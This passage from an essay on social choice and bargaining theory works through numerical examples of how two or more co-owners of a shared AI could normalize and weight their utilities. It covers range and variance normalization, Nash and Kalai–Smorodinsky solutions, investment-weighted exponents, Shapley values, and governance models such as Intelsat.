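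In the example, raising A's share from 64% to 84% increases A's utility by 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. The AI must then be indifferent between these splits. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, 0.2 times A's weight therefore equals 0.2 times B's weight, so the weights are the same.

The derivation is short because the axiom already contains the comparison between people. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure of strength is a normative judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. So an owner with little at stake gets as much weight as an owner with a lot at stake.

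Peitler and Schlag work through a case of this kind. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. The single price would cut the students' consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars would go up. But as a fraction of the most each group could get, the students' surplus would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, while the adults' would rise only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices, and a dollar for the students counts about six times as much as a dollar for the adults. Peitler and Schlag see this as a way to account for the compensation that the adults could pay the students but typically don't. Co-owners who can easily pay each other have less need for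 this weighting.

Symmetry between people and between options does not single out a scale from 0 to 1. Marchant points out in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* that many other normalizations also treat all options alike. For example, a person's scale could run from 0 to the number of levels that the person distinguishes among the options, which would favour people who make finer distinctions.

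### The case for variance

The most developed argument for variance normalization comes from moral philosophy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories correspond to the owners, and the theories' probabilities correspond to the weights. They want theories with equal probability to have equal influence over decisions, which they call equal say. They expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well.

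They reject range normalization because of cases like Sophie's. She gives a probability of 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism in which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if the absolutist theory's probability is only 0.000001%.

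The problem is that when a theory sorts nearly all options into two levels, its entire range is at stake all the time. Owners can differ in the same way. Suppose there are 100 options, and an all-or-nothing owner gives half of them 0 and half of them 1. A second owner gives one option 0, one option 1, and the other 98 about 0.5. Both ranges are 1, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07, so variance normalization gives the second owner about seven times as much weight. This increases the second owner's influence over ordinary decisions. But when the choice is between one of its two extreme options and one of the other 98, its preference is three and a half times as strong as any the all-or-nothing owner can have.

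Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments, one of which is geometric. If there are n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Functions that give every option the same number form a line and have no influence on any choice. The further a function is from this line, the more influence it has. With two options, the function (−4, 1) is five times as far from the line as (3, 4), because its values are 5 apart instead of 1.

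The geometry doesn't settle the choice between range and variance, because the result depends on how we measure distance. Ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. If we instead take the largest difference in any one coordinate as the distance, the same argument gives range normalization. Adding up the absolute differences gives a third rule, which equalizes the average distance from the median and would leave A with 59% of the capacity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right one.

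Their other argument, based on voting power, is better. Suppose the AI ranks options by some total of utilities, and we give one owner a tiny extra weight p. If this owner values one option g more than another, the extra weight reverses the AI's ranking of the two only if the other option was ahead by less than about p × g. When p is small, the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to g. If the ranking reverses, the owner gains g, so the expected benefit is proportional to g².

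The average of g² over randomly chosen pairs of options is twice the variance, so a little extra weight is worth the same to every owner, on the normalized scales, exactly when their variances are equal. If we cared only about how often an owner changes the decision, not how much it gains, we would have to equalize the average of g instead, which gives A 61% of the capacity.

The proof assumes that we know little about the decisions to come. Before we know what the others want, every option must have the same prospects, so that swapping the names of two options changes no probabilities. Almost any combination of totals must be possible. Whether one option is available must be independent of which others are. Two further technical conditions keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite.

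Two companies that share one machine don't fit these assumptions. Without A's utility, the total is just B's, which always falls as A's share rises, so the options don't have equal prospects. The theorem also concerns the first small amount of weight an owner receives, whereas A and B each have a large part of the total. It fits a consortium better, where many owners with small weights adopt one rule for a long series of disputes they can't foresee.

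### Which options set the scale?

Suppose the AI could also leak B's trade secrets, an outcome worth −1 to B and 0 to A. Nobody would choose it, but it doubles the range of B's utilities, which now run from −1 to 1, so range normalization halves B's weight relative to A's. B's share of the capacity falls from 25% to (0.5/2)² = 6.25%. Under variance normalization, the effect depends on the leak's probability in the chosen distribution. If the splits are equally likely, a leak probability of one in a thousand lowers B's share from 37.5% to 36%, and one in a hundred lowers it to 26%.

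Removing options can be just as disruptive, and a restriction on A can even make A better off. If a licence forbids A to use more than 80% of the capacity, A's best case falls to 0.8, and range normalization stretches A's scale to compensate. This raises A's share from 75% to the full 80% that the licence permits.

The axioms allow all of this. Peitler and Schlag require only that adding or removing "comparable" options leave the ranking of the others unchanged. An option is comparable if, for each owner, some lottery over the remaining options is equally good. The lottery can differ between owners, whereas for a redundant option it must be the same for everyone. No lottery over the splits is as bad for B as the leak, so the leak is not comparable and may change the ranking. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that a new option can reverse the order of two old ones and call this arguably unsatisfactory.

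The owners could try to limit the damage by choosing the set of options carefully, for example by using only the options available in the decision at hand. This can go badly, as an example by Pearce, described by Peitler and Schlag, shows. Five kindergarten children are to get one of two plans. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these two plans set the scale, each child's preference counts for one point, and the extra toys win by four to one. The result changes if we include conceivable plans under which one of the other four children dies, because losing one toy is then tiny on their scales.

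Normalizing separately for each decision can also make the AI choose in a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for every rule that equalizes a statistical property of the utilities in this way. For example, three owners with equal weights might rank three plans, from best to worst, as R, Q, P for the first owner, P, R, Q for the second, and Q, P, R for the third. When only two plans are available, the rule gives each owner the same utility gap between them, so the majority wins. The AI then chooses Q over P, R over Q, and P over R.

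Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalize once, across all the decisions that might arise. They think an even stronger reason to do so is that some decisions matter more to one party than to another, which normalizing each decision separately can't reflect. Normalizing once is harder, because the owners have to know roughly how each option compares with all the possible ones.

It also makes today's split depend on options that may never arise. Suppose A and B think they might someday buy a second unit of capacity. If their scales cover this case, A's utility runs from 0 to 2 and B's from 0 to √2. The weight ratio of B to A becomes 1.41, and they should split their current unit equally instead of giving A three quarters. The owners would therefore have to write the list of options into their agreement.

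### Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these normalizations with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares five of them in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and finds none clearly superior in every way. Range normalization, which he calls the dumbest, has surprisingly good formal properties.

One of Armstrong's tests is to add an exact copy of an existing option. Range normalization passes because a copy can't change anyone's best or worst case. Variance normalization fails if it treats every listed option as equally likely. Suppose the AI can carry out every plan that gives B at least half the capacity on either of two identical machines, so each of these plans is listed twice. B's share then rises from 37.5% to 40%, and it approaches 74% as the number of copies grows.

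Another test concerns distinctions that nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal. Suppose the AI will face one of two equally likely situations, and nearly all of A's utility depends on what it does in the first and nearly all of B's on what it does in the second. If the AI can also observe the ink colour in A's situation, its policies can treat blue and black ink differently. A random policy then makes two independent choices in that situation instead of one. The results partly average out, A's variance halves, and variance normalization raises A's weight by about 41%. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because an AI can always draw more distinctions of this kind. Range normalization passes this test as well, because the best and worst policies are worth the same as before.

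The table gives the results for A and B if every split is equally likely, together with Armstrong's findings on the two tests.

| What the rule makes equal | Weight ratio, B to A | A's share | Unaffected by duplicates | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 75% | yes | yes |
| Variance | 1.22 | 62.5% | no | no |
| Average difference between two options | 1.25 | 61% | no | no |
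| Distance from mean to best | 1.5 | 44% | no | yes |
| Distance from worst to mean | 0.75 | 86% | no | yes |

Armstrong nevertheless finds the distance from mean to best the most appealing. The mean is what an owner can expect from a random policy and the best is what it could expect from an AI working only for it, so the distance between them is what the AI can achieve for that owner. Armstrong doesn't see why the worst case should matter at all, and a rule that depends on it seems open to extortion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this normalization because it treats a utility function and its mirror image differently. Because B's utilities are bunched near the top of its range, switching the rule from the best case to the worst nearly doubles A's share, from 44% to 86%.

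One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that range normalization lets extremely remote possibilities determine what we do, and suggested making an extra dollar worth the same to everyone. Armstrong replied that the value of an extra dollar depends only on local properties of a utility function, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. The commenter then noticed a sign error in the proposal. An owner that receives more money values the next dollar less, so the proposal raises its weight. The rule is also circular for A and B, because if it makes a small slice of capacity worth the same to both at the current split, it produces exactly the weights for which that split is best, whatever the split is.

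Other comments support variance normalization. A real AI can't search all its possible policies for the best and the worst, but it can estimate a variance from a sample. Another suggestion is to replace the uniform distribution with one that picks the favourite policy of a randomly chosen party. For A and B, this is the distribution over two favourite outcomes that gives A 75%. Copies of a plan don't affect it, because the number of favourites depends on the number of owners. The leak of B's secrets doesn't affect it either, because it is nobody's favourite.

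This version also has a weakness, because each owner's scale now depends on what the others like best. Under the 80% licence, A's favourite outcome leaves B with a fifth of the capacity and a utility of 0.45. The utility gap between the two favourite outcomes becomes 0.8 for A and 0.55 for B. This raises B's weight and cuts A's share from 75% to 48%, whereas the same licence helped A under range normalization.

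### Adding up gains over the fallbacks

None of these normalizations takes the owners' fallbacks into account, so an owner can end up worse off than with no deal. The relative utilitarian bargaining solution avoids this. It considers only outcomes that leave every owner with at least its fallback, and maximizes the sum of the fractions that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes equal,

(u − d) / (b − d),

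where d is the owner's fallback and b is its best case among those outcomes. With fallbacks of 0, A's share stays at 75% even if the AI could leak B's secrets, because B would rather have no deal.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, bases the argument for this solution on how the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules handle indivisible goods. If two people want the same item, both rules select a coin toss over giving it to either person. But an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility can never strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes, since its value is the average of theirs. Peitler turns this into an axiom: if a rule selects an outcome when randomization is impossible, it must still select that outcome when randomization is allowed. Peitler also assumes that if two outcomes are both optimal, so is any available lottery between them.

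The remaining axioms are Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, and a weak form of Nash's independence. The last requires the solution to stay the same when options are removed, but only if nobody's best case changes and at least one selected outcome remains.

For A and B, the proof starts with an imaginary problem whose only efficient outcomes are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). By symmetry, the rule selects both. If the owners can randomize, both are still optimal, and so is every point on the line between them, where the utilities add up to 1.25. The real feasible set lies on or below this line and touches it at (0.75, 0.5). Each owner's best case in the real set is also 1, so by weak independence (0.75, 0.5) is the solution. The same construction works for any two owners once we rescale their best cases to 1.

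Many people will still think the coin toss is fairer. Peitler replies that its appeal comes partly from things the axioms leave out: people like being treated equally in public, a toss is a natural way to break ties, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. An arbitrator can toss a coin for any of these reasons without giving up expected utility. This is a good answer when the options are exactly tied, but it is less convincing when one owner is only slightly ahead and the rule gives that owner everything.

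Divisible goods raise a similar difficulty. If both companies' utilities were proportional to their capacity, every split would have the same total normalized utility, so any of them would satisfy the rule. If B's utility is instead its share raised to the power 0.99, which is almost a straight line, B gets 37% of the capacity. If A's utility has this slight curve and B's doesn't, B gets 63%. Nash's rule gives B between 49% and 51% in both cases. Range normalization has the same instability, and owners will rarely know their utilities precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

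Peitler also characterizes a version in which each owner's normalized gain has its own fixed weight, to reflect differences in bargaining power. This version replaces the symmetry axiom with two others, which don't determine how large the weights should be.

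## Should an owner who contributes more get more weight?

A and B have so far counted as equals. Suppose instead that A paid 60% of the cost of their machine and B paid 40%, and that A wants influence in proportion to its payment. The companies could do this in at least four ways, which would give A anywhere from 60% to 89% of the capacity.

The simplest way is to divide the capacity itself in the ratio 60 to 40, so x = 0.60.

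The companies could also use the payments as exponents in Nash's product. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, so they can use 3 and 2. With fallbacks of 0, the AI maximizes x³ × (√(1−x))², which is x³(1−x). Moving a small amount of capacity d to A raises x³ by a fraction of about 3d/x and lowers 1−x by a fraction of d/(1−x). These changes cancel when 3/x = 1/(1−x), so x = 0.75.

A third way is to adapt the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule so that the two companies get fractions of their best cases in the ratio 60 to 40, rather than equal fractions. This requires x = 1.5√(1−x). Squaring gives x² + 2.25x − 2.25 = 0, so x is again 0.75.

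Finally, the payments could serve as weights on the range-normalized utilities. The AI then maximizes 0.6x + 0.4√(1−x). B's weight is two thirds of A's, so B gets ((2/3)/2)² = 1/9 of the capacity and A gets the rest, x ≈ 0.889.

The table shows A's share for three different payments.

| What follows the payments | A pays 50% | A pays 60% | A pays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of capacity | 50% | 60% | 80% |
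| Exponents in Nash's product | 66.7% | 75% | 88.9% |
| Fractions of the best case | 61.8% | 75% | 94.4% |
| Weights on range-normalized utilities | 75% | 88.9% | 98.4% |

The second and third methods agree at 60% only by coincidence. If B pays a fifth of the cost, it could get anywhere from a sixty-fourth to a fifth of the machine, depending on the method, so an agreement to give owners "influence in proportion to investment" leaves most of the bargain undecided.

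A larger exponent may also not give A a larger weight. Under Nash's rule with exponents, an owner's implied weight is its exponent divided by its gain, which is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B. The companies therefore have equal weights on the original scales, even though A paid 50% more than B.

### Buying capacity with one's share

Dividing the capacity doesn't require knowing anyone's utility function, but it can be wasteful if the capacity isn't all alike. Suppose the companies own two machines, one suited to training models and one suited to running them. The training machine is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, the other is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and a share of a machine is worth that fraction of its value. If A gets 60% of both machines and B gets 40%, their utilities are 1.8 and 1.2. If each takes the machine it prefers, both get 2.

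A market would find this better division. Vazirani's *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) describes a model by Irving Fisher in which buyers with fixed amounts of money bid for divisible goods until everything is sold. When utilities are linear, as here, the outcome maximizes the product of the buyers' utilities, each raised to the power of that buyer's money. If A has 60 tokens and B has 40, the training machine sells for 60 and the other machine for 40, and each company spends all its tokens on the machine it prefers.

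This is a good argument for exponents, since bidding seems a natural way to use one's share, but it depends on the utilities being linear. If the companies bid for the single machine of the main example, A's 60% of the money buys 60% of the capacity, whereas the exponents give A 75%. The difference comes from B's risk aversion, which reduces B's share under Nash's rule but has no effect in a market for a single good.

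### Exponents as head counts

Nash's symmetry axiom rules out unequal exponents, so to allow them we have to drop it. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out which rules satisfy the remaining axioms. They are the asymmetric Nash solutions, which maximize

(uA − dA)^p × (uB − dB)^q

for some fixed positive p and q. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed such solutions in 1972, as the economists Anbarci and Sun recount. In that earlier work the exponents had nothing to do with payments. The bargainers were unsure of each other's preferences, and each possible type of bargainer had its probability as its exponent.

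The axioms don't determine p and q. If A's exponent is p and B's is 1 − p, A gets a share of 2p/(1 + p), which can be anything between 0 and 1. Every split that leaves both companies something is therefore an asymmetric Nash solution for some exponents, so the owners need a reason beyond the axioms to choose one pair over another.

Kalai's second result is that the asymmetric solutions are exactly the ones we get by applying the ordinary Nash rule to replicated players, which gives us a way to interpret the exponents. For example, exponents of 3 and 2 give the same result as a bargain among five people, three with A's utility function and two with B's. Vazirani calls these numbers the players' "clout".

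For some owners this is almost literally true. If two states share an AI and want every citizen to count equally, their populations are the right exponents. For companies we have to imagine that each 20% stake belongs to a separate bargainer, which is less natural, but weighting by stake has a practical advantage. Under the ordinary Nash rule, if A split itself into three subsidiaries with identical goals, the AI would maximize x³√(1−x) and A's share would rise from 67% to 86%. Under relative utilitarianism it would rise from 75% to 97%. If stakes determine the exponents, A gains nothing by splitting, because its subsidiaries have the same total stake as before.

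The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also resists this manipulation. Three subsidiaries with the same utility function all get the same fraction of the same best case, so A's share stays at 61.8%. Treutlein nevertheless counts this against the rule. In Treutlein's example, two of three owners want the same thing, so whatever benefits one of them benefits the other equally. Without a deal the three have utilities of 2, 2 and 1, and cooperation creates one more unit to divide between the shared goal and the third owner's goal. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives everyone a gain of 0.5. Nash's rule maximizes g²(1−g), where g is the gain of each of the first two owners, so they gain 0.67 each and the third gains 0.33. (The third owner's total is then 1.33; Treutlein's text misprints it as 2.3.)

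Treutlein thinks the even split is wrong because the shared goal gets only half the surplus, even though two owners hold it. If all three owners had different goals, each goal would have received a third.

Whether this is convincing depends on who the two owners are. If they are independent companies that happen to agree, it does seem unfair that they lose influence by agreeing. If they are one company registered twice, the company shouldn't gain influence from the second registration, so Kalai–Smorodinsky handles the case correctly and Nash doesn't. The owners will often have trouble telling these cases apart, but they don't need to if the exponents are based on stakes.

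### What the others would lose

Money is only one kind of contribution. B may have paid less than A but supplied scarce chips, or data that nobody else has. In that case, we could measure an owner's contribution by what the other owners would lose without it.

The best-known way to do this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If the owners join the project one at a time, an owner's Shapley value is the amount by which its arrival increases what the group can earn, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. If A and B are both indispensable, whoever arrives second adds everything the group can earn, so each averages half, even though A paid 60%.

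Suppose A and B can earn $80 million together, and $100 million if company C joins them, while no other group can earn anything. The three can arrive in six orders. C adds $20 million in the two orders in which it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is $6.7 million. A and B get $46.7 million each.

The core is the set of outcomes from which no group of owners can leave and make all its members better off. In this example, A and B could make $80 million without C, so any outcome in the core gives C at most $20 million. Nash's rule with fallbacks of 0 gives each company a third, or $33.3 million. That isn't in the core, because A and B would get only $66.7 million between them.

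The Shapley value can fall outside the core too. If A owns the only suitable chips and needs data from either B or C to earn $60 million, the Shapley values are $40 million for A and $10 million each for B and C. But A and B could drop C and split its $10 million, and A and C could do the same to B. The only outcome in the core gives A the full $60 million. The project needs the data, but since either B or C can supply it, competition between them drives their payment in the core to zero.

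These calculations assume that the owners can pay one another. Treutlein's report contains an example without payments, in which three owners each control their own resources. An owner that pursues only its own goal gets 3 and gives the others nothing, so without a deal each has 3. Owners 1 and 2 each have two other plans. A joint plan gives 2.5 to each of them, and a general plan gives 2 to each of the three owners. Owner 3 has one other plan, which gives 0.5 to each of the first two and nothing to itself.

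If owners 1 and 2 both adopt the joint plan, they get 5 each and owner 3 stays at its fallback of 3. Each time one of them switches from the joint plan to the general plan, owners 1 and 2 lose 0.5 each and owner 3 gains 2. After t switches (a fraction of a switch means using the general plan with some probability), the three owners' gains over their fallbacks are 2 − t/2, 2 − t/2 and 2t. Nash's rule maximizes the product of these gains, so t = 4/3 and the owners get 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. Owner 3 does nothing for the others but gains twice as much as each of them, and owners 1 and 2 would be better off leaving and getting 5 each from the joint plan.

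The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does only slightly better here, giving the owners utilities of 4.41, 4.41 and 5.35. Both rules favour owner 3 because helping it takes little utility from the others. Owner 3 cannot offer the others a net gain in return. It would have to give up 3 to raise each of them by 0.5, and compensating it for that loss would take 0.75 from each of them. Every outcome in the core therefore leaves owner 3 with exactly 3. If owners 1 and 2 share their gains equally, the result is 5, 5 and 3.

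Treutlein's remedy is to bargain from a disagreement point in the core. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, use axioms close to Nash's to derive another remedy. Their rule still maximizes the product of gains over the individual fallbacks, but it considers only outcomes that no group would leave. The rule uses what a group could get on its own to limit the possible outcomes, and doesn't subtract it from anyone's payoff.

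Suppose A and B could earn only $60 million without C. An equal three-way split already gives them $66.7 million together, so Vohra and Ray's rule keeps that split. If they could earn $80 million without C, an equal split would give them too little, so the rule gives them $40 million each and C $20 million, the most C can get in the core. The Shapley value gives C less in both cases, $13.3 million in the first and $6.7 million in the second. Unlike Vohra and Ray's rule, it gives A and B extra for their alternative even when they have no reason to use it. Vohra and Ray call their approach a pragmatic ethic, which moves as close to equality as it can without driving any group away.

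Sometimes no outcome is stable, whatever exponents a consortium chooses. In another of Treutlein's examples, two owners who pursue their separate goals also benefit a third, and the three get 5, 5 and 15. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third drops to 5. The third won't accept an agreement that gives it less than 15, and no agreement that gives it 15 is good enough to stop the other two from cooperating without it.

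### The mutual worth solution

In a 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule for parties with very unequal resources. His mutual worth solution normalizes utilities as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, setting each party's fallback to 0 and its best case to 1, but then maximizes their sum. Treutlein explains that the rule is supposed to reward parties that have a lot to offer. If A could do a great deal for B, then B's best case is far above its fallback, so the normalization scales down B's utility, which gives A more weight.

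The rule doesn't require both parties to gain, and in the running example B would lose. Suppose each company can withdraw the capacity it paid for, 60% for A and 40% for B. Their fallback utilities are then 0.6 and √0.4 ≈ 0.632, and pooling adds no capacity, so neither can gain unless the other loses. With the entire machine, A would gain 0.4 and B would gain 0.368. The weight ratio of B to A is therefore 0.4/0.368 ≈ 1.09, which gives B 29.6% of the capacity, less than the 40% it could have kept.

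The result would be worse if both utilities were proportional to capacity. A could gain 0.4 and B could gain 0.6, so A would have the larger weight and get the whole machine. If B had paid slightly more than half, B would have gotten the whole machine instead.

Armstrong defends maximizing a sum on the grounds that it gives parties a higher expected utility before they know what deals they will face. An owner might accept losing in some deals because it wins more in others. Treutlein objects that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum, so this particular sum needs a better justification. He also argues that a party will stay out of a deal if it expects to lose by it, given what it already believes. This second objection seems decisive for companies that know roughly what they would contribute. Peitler's rule, which never leaves an owner below its fallback, would let A and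 B keep what they have.

The mutual worth solution also doesn't reliably reward contribution when there are more than two parties. In the example with the joint and general plans, it gives the first two owners 4 each and the third owner 7, even more than the third owner got under Nash's rule.

### Does a contribution count twice?

An owner that contributes more will often also have a better fallback. If that fallback already improves its bargaining position, a larger exponent may seem to reward the same contribution twice.

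We can test this with money, using a formula from *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2024), a paper on patent disputes. Each side gets its fallback plus a fraction of the surplus equal to its bargaining weight. Suppose the shared AI earns $100 million, while on their own A would earn $30 million and B $20 million. The surplus is $50 million. If they split it evenly, A ends up with $55 million. If A gets 60% of the surplus, A ends up with $60 million, which matches its share of the payments.

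Whenever the fallbacks are proportional to the payments, the surplus must be too for the total to be proportional. Counting the payments in both the fallbacks and the exponents therefore gives A a proportional return, while counting them only in the fallbacks gives A less. With B's square-root utility, the return is only approximately proportional. If A could run 30% of the present capacity alone and B could run 20%, Nash's rule gives A 57% of the shared machine with equal exponents and 62% with exponents of 60 and 40.

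The worry is justified when the weights come from the fallbacks. Kryskowski and Kryskowski consider two such formulas. One sets A's weight to one half plus half the difference between A's and B's fallbacks, measured as fractions of the total. The other makes the weights proportional to the fallbacks. In the example, the first formula gives A $57.5 million and the second gives A $60 million. The effect is larger if A could earn $50 million alone and B could earn nothing. An even split of the surplus would then give A $75 million, while the first formula would give A $87.5 million. The second would give A the full $100 million, leaving B with nothing even though half of the income depends on B.

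The case for a larger exponent therefore depends on whether the owner can take its contribution back. If A lent chips that it could withdraw tomorrow, its fallback already reflects them, and A needs a further argument for a larger exponent (for instance, that the owners agreed on proportional returns). If A paid cash that the consortium has already spent, the money doesn't improve A's fallback and can count only through the exponent. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), an earlier paper on the same model, allows the bargaining weight to depend on forces unrelated to the fallbacks, and money already spent fits that description.

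### Votes in proportion to investment

In practice, co-owners usually turn contributions into votes, but influence need not be proportional to votes. If A has 60% of the votes and a simple majority decides, A can give itself the entire machine. If decisions need two thirds, neither company can do anything without the other. The Shapley value can measure this too, by counting how often each owner's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. A's power is 1 under the first rule and one half under the second, although A pays the same amount under both.

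Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, weighted each member's vote by its use of the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The founders first estimated this use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including those domestic calls helped the United States, which had traffic to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico and started with 60.1% of the votes.

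Under a simple majority, the other members would have had no power. The founders therefore listed fourteen kinds of important decision that needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% no matter how much the country used the system.

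Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a jointly run project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. Members would invest in return for equity, and countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52%, eight other founding members would share 15%, and the rest would go to later investors and to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Companies could buy equity but not vote.

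A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including what goals and principles the AI should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would then have a veto, because the others hold at most 48% of the votes. But each founder would count equally toward the second requirement, so any four of the nine could also block a decision, even if they had only a few percent of the equity between them.

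These rules determine who can approve the AI's objective, but not how much each member's interests count in it. The same majority could approve weighting members by equity, by population or equally, so the members would still have to choose a weighting.

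## How does each owner's fallback change the compromise?

Suppose B could build its own machine, a quarter the size of the shared one. If the talks fail, B has a utility of √0.25 = 0.5, while A still has nothing. B will therefore refuse any split that gives A more than 75% of the shared capacity.

If s is B's utility √(1−x), then A's utility x is 1 − s². When B's fallback utility is 0.5 and A's is 0, the AI following Nash's rule maximizes (1 − s²)(s − 0.5). This product is largest when 3s² − s − 1 = 0, which gives s = 0.768. A's share is then 41.1%, down from 66.7% when both fallbacks are 0.

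The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each owner the same fraction of their largest possible gain. A can now gain at most 0.75, because B must keep 0.5, and B can gain at most another 0.5. Solving x/0.75 = (s − 0.5)/0.5 gives A 40.6% of the capacity. The relative utilitarian bargaining solution divides each owner's gain by the same maximum and maximizes the sum. This makes B's weight 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times A's and gives A 43.75%.

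| Rule | A's share, B's fallback 0 | A's share, B's fallback 0.5 | B's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 41.1% | 0.27 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 40.6% | 0.27 |
| Relative utilitarian bargaining | 75% | 43.75% | 0.25 |
| Range normalization, all splits | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Variance normalization, all splits | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.11 |

Under Nash's rule, the option to build a small machine raises B's share of the shared machine by 26 percentage points, even though B will never build the small one. Owners therefore have a reason to spend money on alternatives they don't intend to use.

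The three bargaining rules were up to 13 points apart when both fallbacks were 0, and now they are within about 3 points. They are closer because B's fallback rules out the most curved part of the frontier, and on a straight frontier Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky would both choose the midpoint. B's fallback matters more to these two companies than which bargaining rule they use.

### Sums that leave an owner worse off

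Range normalization ignores the fallbacks, so B gets exactly 0.5 and gains nothing by joining. If B could build a machine with 40% of the shared capacity, it would lose by joining under either normalization. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that maximizing the sum of utilities doesn't usually count as a bargaining solution because it can violate individual rationality, the requirement that nobody end up below their fallback.

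Treutlein gives an example where this happens even though the two utilities have the same variance. Player 1 can carry on as usual, which lowers player 2's utility by 3, or hold back, which lowers player 1's own utility by 1. Player 2 can choose a mild plan, which gives player 2 a utility of 3, or a harsh plan, which gives player 2 only 2 and lowers player 1's utility by 3.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
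|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Mild plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries on | Harsh plan | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Holds back | Mild plan | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Holds back | Harsh plan | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a deal, player 1 carries on and player 2 chooses the mild plan, because those are their best choices whatever the other does. Both then get 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the mean utilities are −2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 10 for each player. Variance normalization therefore doesn't change their relative scales, and the sum is largest when player 1 holds back. Player 1 then gets −1 but would have got 0 by refusing the deal. Range normalization gives the same result, since both ranges are 4.

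No other rule could have found a better compromise for these two players. Player 1 already has its best possible outcome, so player 2 has nothing to offer it except a payment. If the units are money, any payment between 1 and 3 would work. Treutlein's own bargaining model excludes such cases by assuming that some outcome makes everyone better off. So the example is evidence against imposing a normalized sum on people who are free to leave, but it doesn't show how to divide a gain when there is one.

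The obvious remedy is to discard every option that leaves someone below their fallback. Here that leaves only the first row, and player 2 forgoes 3 units to spare player 1 a loss of 1. If the owners expect many disputes, they give up a lot this way. Suppose a dispute with the roles reversed is equally likely. Each player would then gain 1 unit on average from a policy of holding back in both disputes. The restriction rules out this policy if the owners apply it to each dispute separately, but not if they apply it to the whole agreement. Treutlein makes a similar point in defence of Nash's rule, which can take the players' expectations over many possible games as its feasible set.

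The owners also have to decide whether to rescale utilities after discarding options. If they keep the scales from the full set, an owner whose fallback changes the outcome can get no more than that fallback. For example, if B's fallback is 0.6, the option with the largest sum of range-normalized utilities among those B would accept gives A 64% of the capacity and B a utility of exactly 0.6.

The relative utilitarian bargaining solution avoids this by recalculating the scales from the options that remain, but the outcome can then change when the owners lose an option they weren't going to choose. Suppose B's fallback is 0.5 and A would get 43.75% of the capacity. A licence that limits A to half the capacity raises A's share to 50%, because it lowers A's best case from 0.75 to 0.5 and so makes each unit of A's utility count for more. Peitler accepts this because Nash's full independence axiom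 is incompatible with the other axioms behind the rule.

The restriction also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. If the AI can serve only one of two owners and they can't randomize, the other owner stays at its fallback. Peitler also designed a negotiation procedure whose equilibria lead only to those of the rule's outcomes that make everyone strictly better off. Peitler proved that, for two players, no procedure's equilibria can produce exactly the rule's full set of outcomes.

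### What happens without a deal?

So far we have treated B's fallback as a given number. In practice the owners may disagree about it, because what B gets without a deal depends on what A does next.

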